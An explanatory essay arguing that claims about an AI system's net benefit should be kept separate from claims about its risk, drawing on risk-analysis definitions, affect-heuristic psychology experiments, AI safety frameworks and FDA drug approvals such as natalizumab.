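# Keeping net-benefit claims separate from risk claims in arguments that AI is safe

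## What a risk claim says and what a net-benefit claim says

People who call an AI system safe can mean that it is unlikely to do serious harm or that the good it does outweighs the harm. Engineers, drug regulators and AI companies have combined these two ideas in different ways, and people arguing about AI often switch from one to the other. A risk claim is a statement of how a system can fail, how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. A net-benefit claim is a statement that a system's expected good exceeds its expected harm, where each possible outcome is weighted by its probability.

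Suppose a company offers a city an AI system that ranks emergency calls so that ambulances go first to the most urgent. A councillor asks how the system can go wrong, and the company's representative replies that it will cut the average wait by three minutes and save forty lives a year. The councillor then asks which calls it gets wrong, and the representative answers that no other product would do the city as much good. Both answers may be true, but the councillor still does not know any of the ways the system can fail.

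### The parts of a risk claim

A proper answer would start with hazards, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define as potential sources of harm in *Safety aspects* (2014), their guide for people who write safety standards. Here the hazard is an automated ranking that controls where ambulances go. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish hazard from risk with the example of an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner.

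A failure mode is a specific way a system can fail and cause harm. For example, a caller having a stroke slurs her words, and the system classifies her as drunk and moves her call to the bottom of the queue. Knowing this helps the councillor, but she also needs to know how often it will happen and how badly it will harm patients.

Kaplan and Garrick, two risk consultants who drew many of their examples from nuclear power, turned these needs into a definition. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario *s* comes with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

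R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still defines risk by the same three questions, none of which is about benefits. Its glossary entry *Probabilistic risk analysis* calls them the "risk triplet".

The list can be reduced to one number, the expected value, by multiplying each probability by its damage and adding up the results. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, includes this number among the five most common technical meanings of "risk". Kaplan and Garrick think it is misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people and the certainty of killing one person both come to one expected death, but a city would prepare for them differently.

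A more awkward problem is that the list of scenarios is never complete. Kaplan and Garrick concede this, and add a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of. They argue that the past record gives some evidence of this category's probability, since such scenarios have not happened so far, and a longer record suggests that they are rarer. This is a reasonable reply for a type of reactor with decades of operation behind it, but an AI model released last month has too short a record to provide much evidence. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, cannot fill the gap by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) warns that a red team that identifies no risks has not shown that the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection. "Our testers found nothing" becomes a risk claim only when someone adds how likely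 the testers were to find a fault if there was one.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a system from causing harm. For example, the city might have a human dispatcher listen to every call that the system ranks as minor. Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place, which here includes the risk to stroke patients whom both the system and the dispatcher miss. Kaplan and Garrick write that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. If that is right, the company's answers at the council meeting did some harm themselves, because a dispatcher who knows that the system misjudges slurred speech can listen for it.

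Absolute risk is the risk a system poses, stated without comparing it to other systems or subtracting its benefits. If the system and the dispatcher together will miss six strokes a year, the risk claim should report all six, even if the old method missed nine and faster ambulances save forty other people. People usually contrast absolute risk with marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes models that pose absolute risk but little marginal risk, because competitors' models are just as dangerous.

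Kaplan and Garrick distrust the term "absolute risk" because they take it to mean a risk that exists apart from anyone's knowledge, and they argue that any attempt to identify such a risk finds only "somebody else's perceived risk". "Absolute" does not have that meaning in the definition above. Two analysts with different evidence can reach different estimates of a system's absolute risk, and each should state how uncertain the estimate is.

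### Two systems with the same net benefit

Suppose we could measure the benefits and losses of two systems on a single scale. System A brings a benefit of 1,000 and has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000. System B brings a benefit of 5,900 and has a 50% chance of causing the same loss.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 1,000 | 5,900 |
| Size of the possible loss | 10,000 | 10,000 |
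| Chance of the loss | 1% | 50% |
| Expected loss | 100 | 5,000 |
| Net benefit | 900 | 900 |
| Chance of loss at which the net benefit is zero | 10% | 59% |

Someone who hears only the figure 900 cannot tell these systems apart, although B is fifty times as likely to fail and people living near it should plan for the loss. More generally, if *G* is the benefit, *p* the chance of failure and *L* the loss, then the net benefit is *G* − *pL*. For any *p* from 0 to 1, some value of *G* makes the net benefit 900.

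The figure is also only as accurate as its estimate of *p*. If A's true chance of failure is 10%, its expected loss is 1,000 and its net benefit is zero. Anyone who doubts the 900 therefore has to ask where the 1% came from, which means asking for the risk claim.

A and B would each lose their net benefit if the risk were nine percentage points higher than estimated. But people who estimate rare events tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a few points, because they have few failures to count. An estimate of 1% can easily be ten times too low, while an estimate of 50% can be at most two times too low. A modest number of trials will also show whether the 50% estimate is roughly right. A's net benefit therefore depends more than B's on careful analysis of how the system fails, even though A looks much safer.

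### Why the dependence runs one way

A net-benefit claim cannot replace a risk estimate, because calculating a net benefit requires subtracting an estimate of harm. People who assert a net benefit without estimating the risk are still assuming a value for it, usually zero. A risk estimate, however, does not require an estimate of the benefit. The ambulance company could list every failure mode, with its probability and the damage it would cause, without knowing whether the system saves forty lives a year or none.

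A trial appears to be an exception. The city could have the new system rank half the calls and the old method rank the rest, then count the deaths in each group. If fewer people die under the new system, the city has evidence of a net benefit without having listed any failure modes.

The trial is good evidence about harms common enough to show up in it, but poor evidence about rarer ones. Suppose that on any given day there is one chance in 10,000 that a fault sends every ambulance to the same address. A trial of 1,000 days has about a 90% chance of ending without this happening. Over twenty years of use, the chance that it happens at least once is slightly over 50%. Officials who treat the trial as proof of a net benefit over those twenty years have implicitly assumed a probability for the worst failure.

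A risk claim involves value judgments, because somebody has to decide which harms to count, and whether a delayed ambulance is a harm if the patient recovers. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concluded that debates become much clearer when participants try to separate facts from values, but that a clean separation is often impossible. That is a reason for analysts to state which harms they counted, but they still don't need to estimate benefits.

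### Accepting a risk

Neither claim is enough to decide whether the city should switch the system on. That requires an acceptance decision, in which someone with the authority agrees to tolerate the residual risk.

Institutions that deal with hazards have long separated this decision from the estimate of risk. In *The Nature of Risk Assessment* (1983), a committee of the US National Academies examined how federal agencies handled substances that might cause cancer. It used "risk assessment" to mean describing possible harm and the uncertainties in that description. It used "risk management" to mean choosing among regulatory options, which includes judging whether a risk is acceptable and also weighing political, social, economic and engineering information. ISO/IEC likewise separate risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates the risk, from risk evaluation, which determines whether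 the risk exceeds a tolerable level.

ISO and IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society. Calling something safe in this sense means that someone has judged its risk tolerable. ISO and IEC advise writers of standards to avoid the word where they can, and to write "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". The word is even harder to interpret in drug law, where it also covers benefits.

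Kaplan and Garrick leave benefits out of their definition of risk but insist on including them in the decision to accept a risk: "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" A rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, likewise argues against considering risks apart from a technology's benefits, and challenges the idea that some risks are too small to matter.

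Even when the net benefit is positive, they consider a risk unacceptable if people could get the same benefit with less risk, or could reduce the risk at small cost. If a safeguard costing 20 halved system A's chance of failure, the expected loss would fall from 100 to 50, and the net benefit would rise from 900 to 930. Running A without the safeguard would then be a mistake, even though its net benefit of 900 is positive. Someone who knew only that net benefit would not know there was a risk to reduce.

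The two kinds of claim serve different purposes. Engineers need a risk claim to decide where to put a safeguard, and dispatchers need one to know what to listen for. An inspector needs one to check a system against an acceptance criterion, which is a level of risk, fixed in advance, above which nobody may use the system. A net-benefit claim helps people choose between options, as when a city can afford either the AI system or four more ambulances. People need both claims to decide whether to release a system, pay for another safeguard, or withdraw a system that people have come to depend on.

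The developer of an advanced AI system usually decides whether its risks are acceptable. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to specifying acceptance criteria, determining whether their models' risks are acceptable, and deciding on that basis whether to proceed. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, note that the companies choose the acceptable level themselves but must do so in advance, so that they can't relax it as a release approaches. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release. To check such a decision, outsiders therefore need the company to state the risk separately from its reasons for taking it.

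A safety case is one of two kinds of document meant to supply such a statement. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for the most capable AI systems. In the paper's example, a risk is unacceptable if the system's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year.

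A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It applies to all of those models, whereas a safety case applies to one system. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework defined capability levels and the safeguards each required to keep risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). The April 2026 version has a wider purpose. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says the policy sets out how the company identifies and evaluates risks, how it makes decisions about development and deployment, and how it aims "to make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The policy therefore covers risk claims, acceptance decisions and net-benefit claims.

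## How a claim about benefits comes to replace an analysis of failures

When the councillor asked how the ambulance system could go wrong, the company's representative talked about lives saved. This is the plainest way to substitute a net-benefit claim for a risk claim, and there are at least three others. The word "safe" can change meaning halfway through an argument. A reviewer can deduct the benefits before writing down a risk rating, so readers see only the result. A speaker can argue at length that the benefits exceed the harm while merely asserting that the harm is small. People who write about AI have done some of these things and come close to others, though several openly weigh benefits against risks.

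### Answering a question about failure with benefits

Written out as an argument, the representative's answer is short:

1. The system will do a great deal of good.
2. Therefore, the system will not do serious harm.

The conclusion needs another premise, such as that systems which do a great deal of good rarely do serious harm. People seldom state this premise, perhaps because it is hard to believe. Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist, does not accept it even in *Why AI Will Save the World*, his essay arguing for AI's benefits. He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that these were often technologies "otherwise enormously beneficial to our welfare".

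His firm was less careful later that month in its blurb for *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a recorded conversation between him and another partner. The firm promises to explain "why AI won't destroy the world. In fact, it may save it." The words "in fact" usually introduce a stronger version of the previous claim, as in "She isn't poor. In fact, she's a millionaire." Being a millionaire rules out being poor, but a technology that may save the world may also destroy it. Someone who has shown that AI may save the world therefore still has to show that it won't destroy it.

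The essay goes further than its blurb. In answer to one of its headings, "Will AI kill us all?", Andreessen writes that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", and that it is not software that will spring to life and decide to murder everyone. This is the right kind of answer because it denies a particular failure mode, whether or not he supports the denial well enough.

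### When "safe" changes its meaning

An argument can slide from one meaning of "safe" to the other:

1. This model does more good than harm, so it is safe.
2. Safe models are unlikely to cause serious harm.
3. Therefore, this model is unlikely to cause serious harm.

Each of the first two lines is defensible by itself, but only because "safe" means "worth having" in line 1 and "unlikely to cause serious harm" in line 2. System B, with a net benefit of 900 and a 50% chance of losing 10,000, is safe in the first sense but not the second. To show that a system is safe in the second sense, the speaker would have to estimate the risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion.

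The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, comes close to this when he discusses open-source AI, whose developers publish its code and parameters. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that releasing current systems this way may be "more beneficial than detrimental to safety", because it lets academics do safety research. He does not equivocate, because he weighs safety benefits against safety harms and separately claims that the systems of the time were apparently not yet powerful enough to be catastrophically dangerous. He also names failures specific to open systems, which are that attackers find weaknesses more easily and developers cannot repair those weaknesses after release.

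Shortening this argument to "open models are safe" loses most of it. Bengio's sum concerns the total risk from AI, including the risk from future systems that academic research might make safer. It doesn't estimate how likely a particular open model is to help somebody commit a serious crime. A model could be quite likely to do so and still reduce the total risk, if it enabled research that made future systems sufficiently safer.

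### Subtracting benefits before writing down the risk

Suppose a reviewer examines System B, which has an expected loss of 5,000 and a benefit of 5,900. The reviewer thinks the benefit outweighs the loss and writes "risk: none". City officials then read this as an ordinary risk rating, subtract zero from the benefit, and get a net benefit of 5,900 instead of 900. They have counted the benefit twice, and they cannot find the mistake because the reviewer never wrote down the 5,000.

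Some survey questions record only the result of subtracting risks from benefits. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) uses a US survey with one question answered on a scale from 1, "risks definitely outweigh the benefits", to 7, "benefits definitely outweigh the risks". Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and also to put millions of people out of work might answer 4. So might someone who expects AI to change very little. The researchers don't hide this, since they label the measure "Benefits Outweigh Risks" and ask separately about concerns such as phone scams and lost jobs. But a journalist who reported the average answer as a measure of how dangerous Americans think AI is would make the same mistake as the city officials.

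### Asserting that the harm is small

A writer can devote pages to a system's benefits and only a sentence to its harm. The argument is then that the benefits exceed the harm because the benefits are enormous and the harm is small. This reasoning is valid, unlike the inference from "does good" to "does no harm", but the premise that the harm is small lacks support.

Shin (2023) in *Fortune* quotes Andreessen's description of AI as "quite possibly the most important—and best—thing our civilization has ever created". Calling AI the "best" thing means weighing its benefits against its harms, so it requires some estimate of the harms. Andreessen's argument that AI won't cause a catastrophe relies heavily on the claim that people control AI. If people control every AI system, present and future, the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI escaping control is about zero. But his opponents doubt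 that people will keep control, and saying that people control AI as they do any other technology gives them no reason to stop doubting. Human control also would not rule out disasters that people cause on purpose.

Bengio makes roughly this complaint about arguments for not worrying. He writes that the people who offer them "cannot provide a technical methodology for demonstrably and satisfyingly controlling" even current general-purpose systems. Andreessen complains that people who warn of catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that danger was near.

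It is reasonable to ask that a risk claim describe how the failure would happen and what would count as evidence of it. Bengio admits that nobody has a quantitative model of where AI is heading, so he relies on qualitative arguments and on a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. But those who claim that people control AI should likewise say what they would expect to see if that claim were false.

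Bengio also argues from net benefit, and does so openly. He replies to people who fear delaying AI's benefits that a rational decision must weigh the pros and cons, and that quickly doubling life expectancy is not worth much if it comes with a risk of everybody dying. He concludes that caution is "clearly preferable when adding up the risks and benefits". He does not add them up, so "clearly" seems too strong. Still, readers can tell that he is making a net-benefit claim and can ask him for the figures, whereas people who hear only that a system is safe may not realise that there are any figures to ask for.

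### Why listeners miss the substitution

The councillor noticed that the representative had not answered her question. Many people might have missed this, because they do not fully separate judgments of risk and benefit.

Psychologists who ask people to rate hazards have long found that the more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they think it is. People tend to rate smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and X-rays the other way round. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, asked Americans to rate the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies, and found the inverse relation robust on two different measures. They also found that people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse.

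This is a mistake unless useful things really are less dangerous, and in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) suspect that they tend to be more dangerous. Their reasoning is that highly beneficial activities may be dangerous or not, but societies tend to ban dangerous activities that bring little benefit. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and do not measure it. If they are right, someone who learns that a technology is very useful should, if anything, raise her estimate of its risk.

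Finucane and colleagues proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing from their general feeling about it, rather than working out each separately. They called this the affect heuristic. It predicts that people in a hurry should show a stronger inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, since they have less time to assess the two separately.

To test the prediction, the researchers had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for risk and for benefit. Twenty-eight students had about five seconds for each rating, and the other 26 had no time limit. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because opinions of them were extreme. A correlation of −1 would mean that the benefit rating fell in a straight line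 as the risk rating rose, and 0 would mean no such tendency. The average was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others.

This is weak evidence by itself. The difference only approached statistical significance (p = 0.05), even on a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction. Comparing students on one item at a time gave a wider gap, with correlations averaging −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without.

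### Information about benefits changes judgments of risk

The second experiment by Finucane and colleagues is closer to what happened at the council meeting. Just over 200 University of Oregon students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about each technology and rated it again. Some students read only that the benefits were high. Others read only that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low.

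The high-benefit passage on nuclear power described it as independent of oil imports and able to meet growing demand for electricity, with no mention of accidents or radioactive waste. Yet after reading the high-benefit passages, students on average gave all three technologies lower *risk* ratings than before. Information about risk also changed benefit ratings. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

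This reaction was a tendency, and many readers did not show it. A passage changed the judgment it was about in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. Within that half, the other judgment moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of trials, moved the opposite way in 23%, and did not change in the rest. Both judgments moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of all trials.

The tendency has replicated well. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same passages and a statistical method that accounted for each person rating three technologies. The table gives the average change in the judgment that the passage did not mention.

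| What people read | Judgment the passage did not mention | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Under the affect heuristic, people who read about low benefits should judge the risk to be higher, but they did not. Efendić and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may not provoke much feeling, or that people may sense that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. If the result carries over to public debate, promoters can lower people's estimates of a technology's risk by praising its benefits, but critics cannot raise those estimates by disputing the benefits. However, nobody has shown this for people who hear a promoter first and then a critic, which is the usual order.

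The same confusion can also help critics. The largest change in the table came from passages about high risk, which lowered people's estimates of benefit by one point. A person who learns that an AI system is dangerous may wrongly conclude that it is not very useful.

### Feeling or arithmetic

Neither experiment establishes that feelings are responsible, as Efendić and colleagues stress. Perhaps people simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Finucane and colleagues also discuss the possibility that people asked about risk instead work out and report "net riskiness", the difference between risk and benefit.

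A reader who reasons analytically might lower her risk rating after reading a passage only about benefits, though the researchers expected that she would not. If she reports net riskiness, she subtracts the new benefit from the risk, and her "risk" rating should fall just as the students' ratings did. The time-pressure experiment is some evidence against this explanation, since people in a hurry should do less arithmetic, but its main result was the weak one.

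Under either explanation, a risk rating can fall because somebody mentioned a benefit, even though the question was only about risk. The reviewer who wrote "risk: none" for System B may not have intended to subtract anything.

### How people judge the risks and benefits of AI

The inverse relation also appears when people judge AI. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI researchers. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, which included "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The correlation between a person's average risk rating and average benefit rating was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the researchers.

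These figures do not show that anyone was confused. An AI that considers humans a threat would be both dangerous and useless, so a person who happened to be given several such scenarios would have good reason to rate the risk high and the benefit low. Only the experiments, in which the researchers chose what people read, show that information about one can change judgments of the other.

Brauner and colleagues also asked survey participants whether each scenario would be positive or negative overall, and estimated how much perceived risk and perceived benefit contributed to the answer. Perceived benefit had about twice the influence of perceived risk among the public, and about three times the influence among the researchers. The researchers' overall verdicts correlated at 0.71 with perceived benefit and −0.42 with perceived risk. A researcher's favourable verdict is therefore a better guide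 to how useful they think AI will be than to how dangerous they think it will be.

Some recent surveys measure perceived benefits and risks separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, uses four questions about AI's benefits to society and four about its risks, on the grounds that the two "need not be opposite ends of a single scale".

People seem to separate risk from benefit to some extent, at least when researchers ask about each in turn. In *LLMs for health* (2026), people who had used AI chatbots, or who trusted institutions more, saw greater benefits in using chatbots for health. People with more education, or with left-wing politics, saw greater risks. If respondents were reporting a single feeling twice, we would expect the same characteristics to predict both answers.

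Rating risk and benefit on separate scales still does not produce a risk claim. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) criticises most surveys for asking only how risky people find an AI application overall, not what they think the risk is. For instance, Germans rate AI that decides legal cases as very risky, but the rating does not show whether they fear biased judgments, invented evidence or the lack of an appeal. Asking about each failure separately would also make it harder for respondents to answer from a general feeling.

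### Expert reviewers and companies

The people in the experiments were students and online participants, who read a paragraph and picked a number. A professional safety reviewer may spend weeks on a system and has to write down how it could fail. That task is very different, so we can't conclude from the experiments that reviewers also let benefits influence their estimates of risk.

The researchers in the German-led survey are not a good substitute for reviewers either. Brauner and colleagues recruited them through academic contacts and published email addresses, 11 of the 119 reported only basic knowledge of AI, and none was assessing a real system. The inverse relation between risk and benefit was weaker in their answers than in the public sample's. This might mean that expertise helps people keep the two apart, but the groups differed in many other ways. For example, the researchers were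 much younger and answered in English instead of German.

Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015), in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*, ran four studies on whether expertise and the generality of the question affect this relation, and Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) say expertise might exempt people from it. But these studies concern hazards in general, and reviewers of AI systems work in a field where experts have had few chances to check their estimates against what happened. Reviewers also risk confirmation bias, looking mainly for evidence that supports the conclusion they expect.

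We can infer even less from the experiments about why companies and investors talk about benefits. They may confuse the two claims themselves, believe net benefit is the right standard, or want to sell something. TIME, citing The Information, reports that Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Bengio thinks many arguments for speeding up AI come from people with a financial interest of this kind. Such an interest is a good reason to ask them for a risk claim, but it does not show that their conclusions are false.

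The question about reviewers, at least, would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same technical file on an AI system, add a page about the system's benefits to one group's copies, and count the failure modes each group finds.

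## Drug approval, where "safe" means that benefits outweigh risks

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. In its 2023 guidance to companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products*, the FDA explains that all drugs can have adverse effects, so showing that a drug is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency calls this judgment a benefit-risk assessment.

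Someone who calls an AI model safe because its benefits exceed its harms can therefore cite drug approval as a respectable precedent. But a drug company has to prove the benefit, describe the risks separately, and say which patients should take the drug and for what.

### How the FDA reaches its verdict

The law requires effectiveness separately from safety, and a company needs "substantial evidence" of it, a standard that covers both the quality and the quantity of the evidence. A harmless sugar pill fails this test. A drug that shrinks tumours passes it, but still fails the safety test if it kills more patients than it saves. The FDA also warns that studies of what patients prefer cannot make up for missing evidence of effectiveness. The ambulance company's representative could simply tell the council that the system would save forty lives a year. A drug company would have to demonstrate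 that benefit and still explain the failures to the agency.

FDA reviewers organise their assessment in a table called the Benefit-Risk Framework. It has four rows of findings and a conclusion:

| Row | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How serious the disease is and which of its effects matter most to patients |
| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work and which patients they fail |
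| Benefit | How large the effect is, how long it lasts, who gets it and how far to trust the trials |
| Risk and risk management | How severe, likely and reversible each harm is, whether the drug causes it, and whether doctors can predict or prevent it |
| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks for these patients, and under what restrictions |

In each of the first four rows, reviewers write the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions in another. The risk row is close to Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk and also covers what the trials may have missed, for instance because they were too short or left out older patients. Large benefits would not justify writing "none" in the risk row, because they belong in a different row.

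This layout separates the two claims on paper, but a reviewer impressed by a drug's benefits may still estimate its risks differently than she otherwise would. The same team may also work on both rows.

The final weighing is a matter of judgment. Jim Smith, who directs the FDA's Office of New Drug Policy, says in the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that there is "no set formula". Companies may submit calculations that combine benefits and risks in one analysis, but the FDA considers the results of little use on their own. Outsiders therefore cannot check the verdict by redoing a calculation, though they can read the reviews the FDA publishes of approved drugs and disagree about a particular row.

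The FDA's judgment that a drug is safe also covers only the use described on the drug's label. The agency tolerates less risk in a drug for healthy people, or for a disease with many gentler treatments, than in a drug for a deadly disease with no gentler treatments. The same drug could therefore be safe for one group of patients and unsafe for another. The agency refuses a drug that would do more harm than good among its intended patients overall, even if some of them would benefit, unless doctors can identify those patients.

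### Natalizumab and a rare brain infection

Smith's example of a difficult assessment is natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis that Biogen Idec sells as Tysabri. Multiple sclerosis damages the brain and spinal cord, usually in attacks called relapses, and many patients become steadily more disabled. Natalizumab is an antibody that patients receive by drip every four weeks. It probably works by stopping inflammatory white blood cells from moving from the blood into the brain.

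Biogen ran two large trials of natalizumab. In *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab for relapsing multiple sclerosis* (2006), 627 patients received natalizumab and 315 received a placebo. *Natalizumab plus interferon beta-1a for relapsing multiple sclerosis* reports on a trial of 1,171 patients who had relapsed while taking interferon, an older treatment. All of them stayed on interferon, and 589 also received natalizumab.

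In the first-year results, patients on natalizumab alone had 0.25 relapses a year against 0.74 on placebo, a 66% reduction, according to the FDA's *Natalizumab (Tysabri) for Multiple Sclerosis* (2006), a briefing document for its outside advisers. Adding natalizumab to interferon cut relapses by 54%. The usual first treatments cut them by about 30%.

The FDA had required two years of data for earlier multiple sclerosis drugs, but it approved natalizumab on 23 November 2004 with about one year of data. It judged the drug's large effect reasonably likely to last, and required Biogen to finish the trials. Reviewers knew of allergic reactions and some extra infections. In the trial of natalizumab alone, 2.1% of patients on the drug had a serious infection, against 1.3% on placebo. The drug did not look much riskier than its competitors.

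Three months later, Biogen told the agency that two patients in the interferon trial had progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables people. A common, normally harmless virus causes it when the immune system is weak. One patient, a woman of 46, had received 37 infusions, and her doctors at first took her symptoms for worsening multiple sclerosis. She died in February 2005. The other, a man of 46, survived with severe disability. Biogen stopped selling the drug on 28 February. By then, about 7,000 people had received up to three doses outside the trials.

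The company then looked for more cases among its trial patients. Of 2,248 people in the multiple sclerosis studies, 2,046 took part in the review, and almost all of them had a neurological examination and a brain scan. The examinations found no new cases, but the old records contained one. A man of 60 had died in December 2003 after taking natalizumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and his doctors had diagnosed a brain tumour. When Biogen re-examined the tissue, it found PML, so a patient had died of the disease before the drug was approved, although nobody had recognised a case by then.

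The trials were too small to rule out such a rare infection. The FDA's public warning, *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*, reported that about 1,100 multiple sclerosis patients had taken the drug for a year or more when it was approved. If each of them had a one-in-1,000 chance of PML, there was still about a one-in-three chance that none would get it. Researchers later used the trials to estimate the actual rate, which was one in 1,000 for patients who had received an average of 18 monthly doses. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis* reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000 for that estimate.

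### Weighing the infection against the disease

By early 2006 Biogen had two-year results and wanted to sell natalizumab again. The table shows the outcomes expected among 1,000 patients, based on the trial of natalizumab alone and the estimated infection rate.

| Outcome per 1,000 patients | Placebo | Natalizumab |
|---|---|---|
| Relapses in the first year | 740 | 250 |
| Patients whose disability worsened within two years | 290 | 170 |
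| Patients with PML after about 18 doses | None expected | About 1 |

For every patient who gets PML, 120 avoid worsening disability, but these outcomes are not equally bad. A patient whose disability has worsened may still be walking and working. The benefit was also measured against a placebo, so patients who do well on interferon would gain less by switching, and would run the same risk of PML. FDA staff pointed out that many patients have a fairly benign form of multiple sclerosis, and that the risk of PML might be unacceptable for them. Because the risk was "not well-quantified", the staff could not say which patients should accept it.

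The FDA's twelve advisers voted unanimously in March 2006 to bring natalizumab back, but Psychiatric Times' *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval Tysabri* reports that five of them opposed its use as a first treatment. The FDA allowed sales to resume on 5 June. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explains that the drug was meant for people who had not responded adequately to other treatments or could not tolerate them. Patients were to take it alone because too little was known about how other immune drugs would affect the risk. According to FDAnews (2006), the agency acknowledged that more patients would die because of the drug. Natalizumab still counted as safe in the FDA's sense, because the agency judged that its benefits outweighed its risks.

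Patients could get natalizumab only through a restricted programme called TOUCH, which two FDA officials, Jones and Katz, describe in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*. Every patient, prescriber and infusion centre has to enrol. Before each infusion, staff go through a checklist with the patient, and if any answer is worrying, they must get the prescriber's permission to continue. If the centre doesn't return the checklist, Biogen generally stops sending the drug for that patient.

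Because the programme recorded almost everyone, researchers could identify three risk factors for PML: antibodies showing past exposure to the virus, more than two years of treatment, and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. In January 2012 the FDA (2012) counted 201 cases among about 96,582 patients worldwide, or 2.1 per 1,000. It estimated the risk for people with all three factors at 11 per 1,000.

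The overall rate kept rising. *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab discontinuation in patients with multiple sclerosis?* reports that it had reached 4.22 per 1,000 by June 2016. That is well above the top of the range estimated from the trials. The early estimate was reasonable for 18 months of treatment, but people with a lifelong disease stay on a drug that works, and the risk rises the longer they take it. Applying the trial figure to long-term use would have understated the infection risk about fourfold.

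The 2023 American label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, estimates the risk separately for each group of patients. The risk is about 1 in 10,000 for people without the antibodies and reaches 7 in 1,000 for some people with all three risk factors, a seventyfold difference between patients taking the same drug for the same disease.

*The TOUCH program and natalizumab* objects that some doctors do not test for the antibodies, and that those who do need not send the results to the company or tell the patient. Jones and Katz end the summary of their talk by asking "Does it really help?" TOUCH certainly helped people measure the risk, but it is harder to say whether it prevented many deaths, because no treatment reliably prevents or cures PML.

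### Rofecoxib and harms that look ordinary

Doctors noticed the natalizumab infections quickly because people with multiple sclerosis almost never get PML. Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) caused heart attacks. These are common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack on rofecoxib had little reason to suspect the drug.

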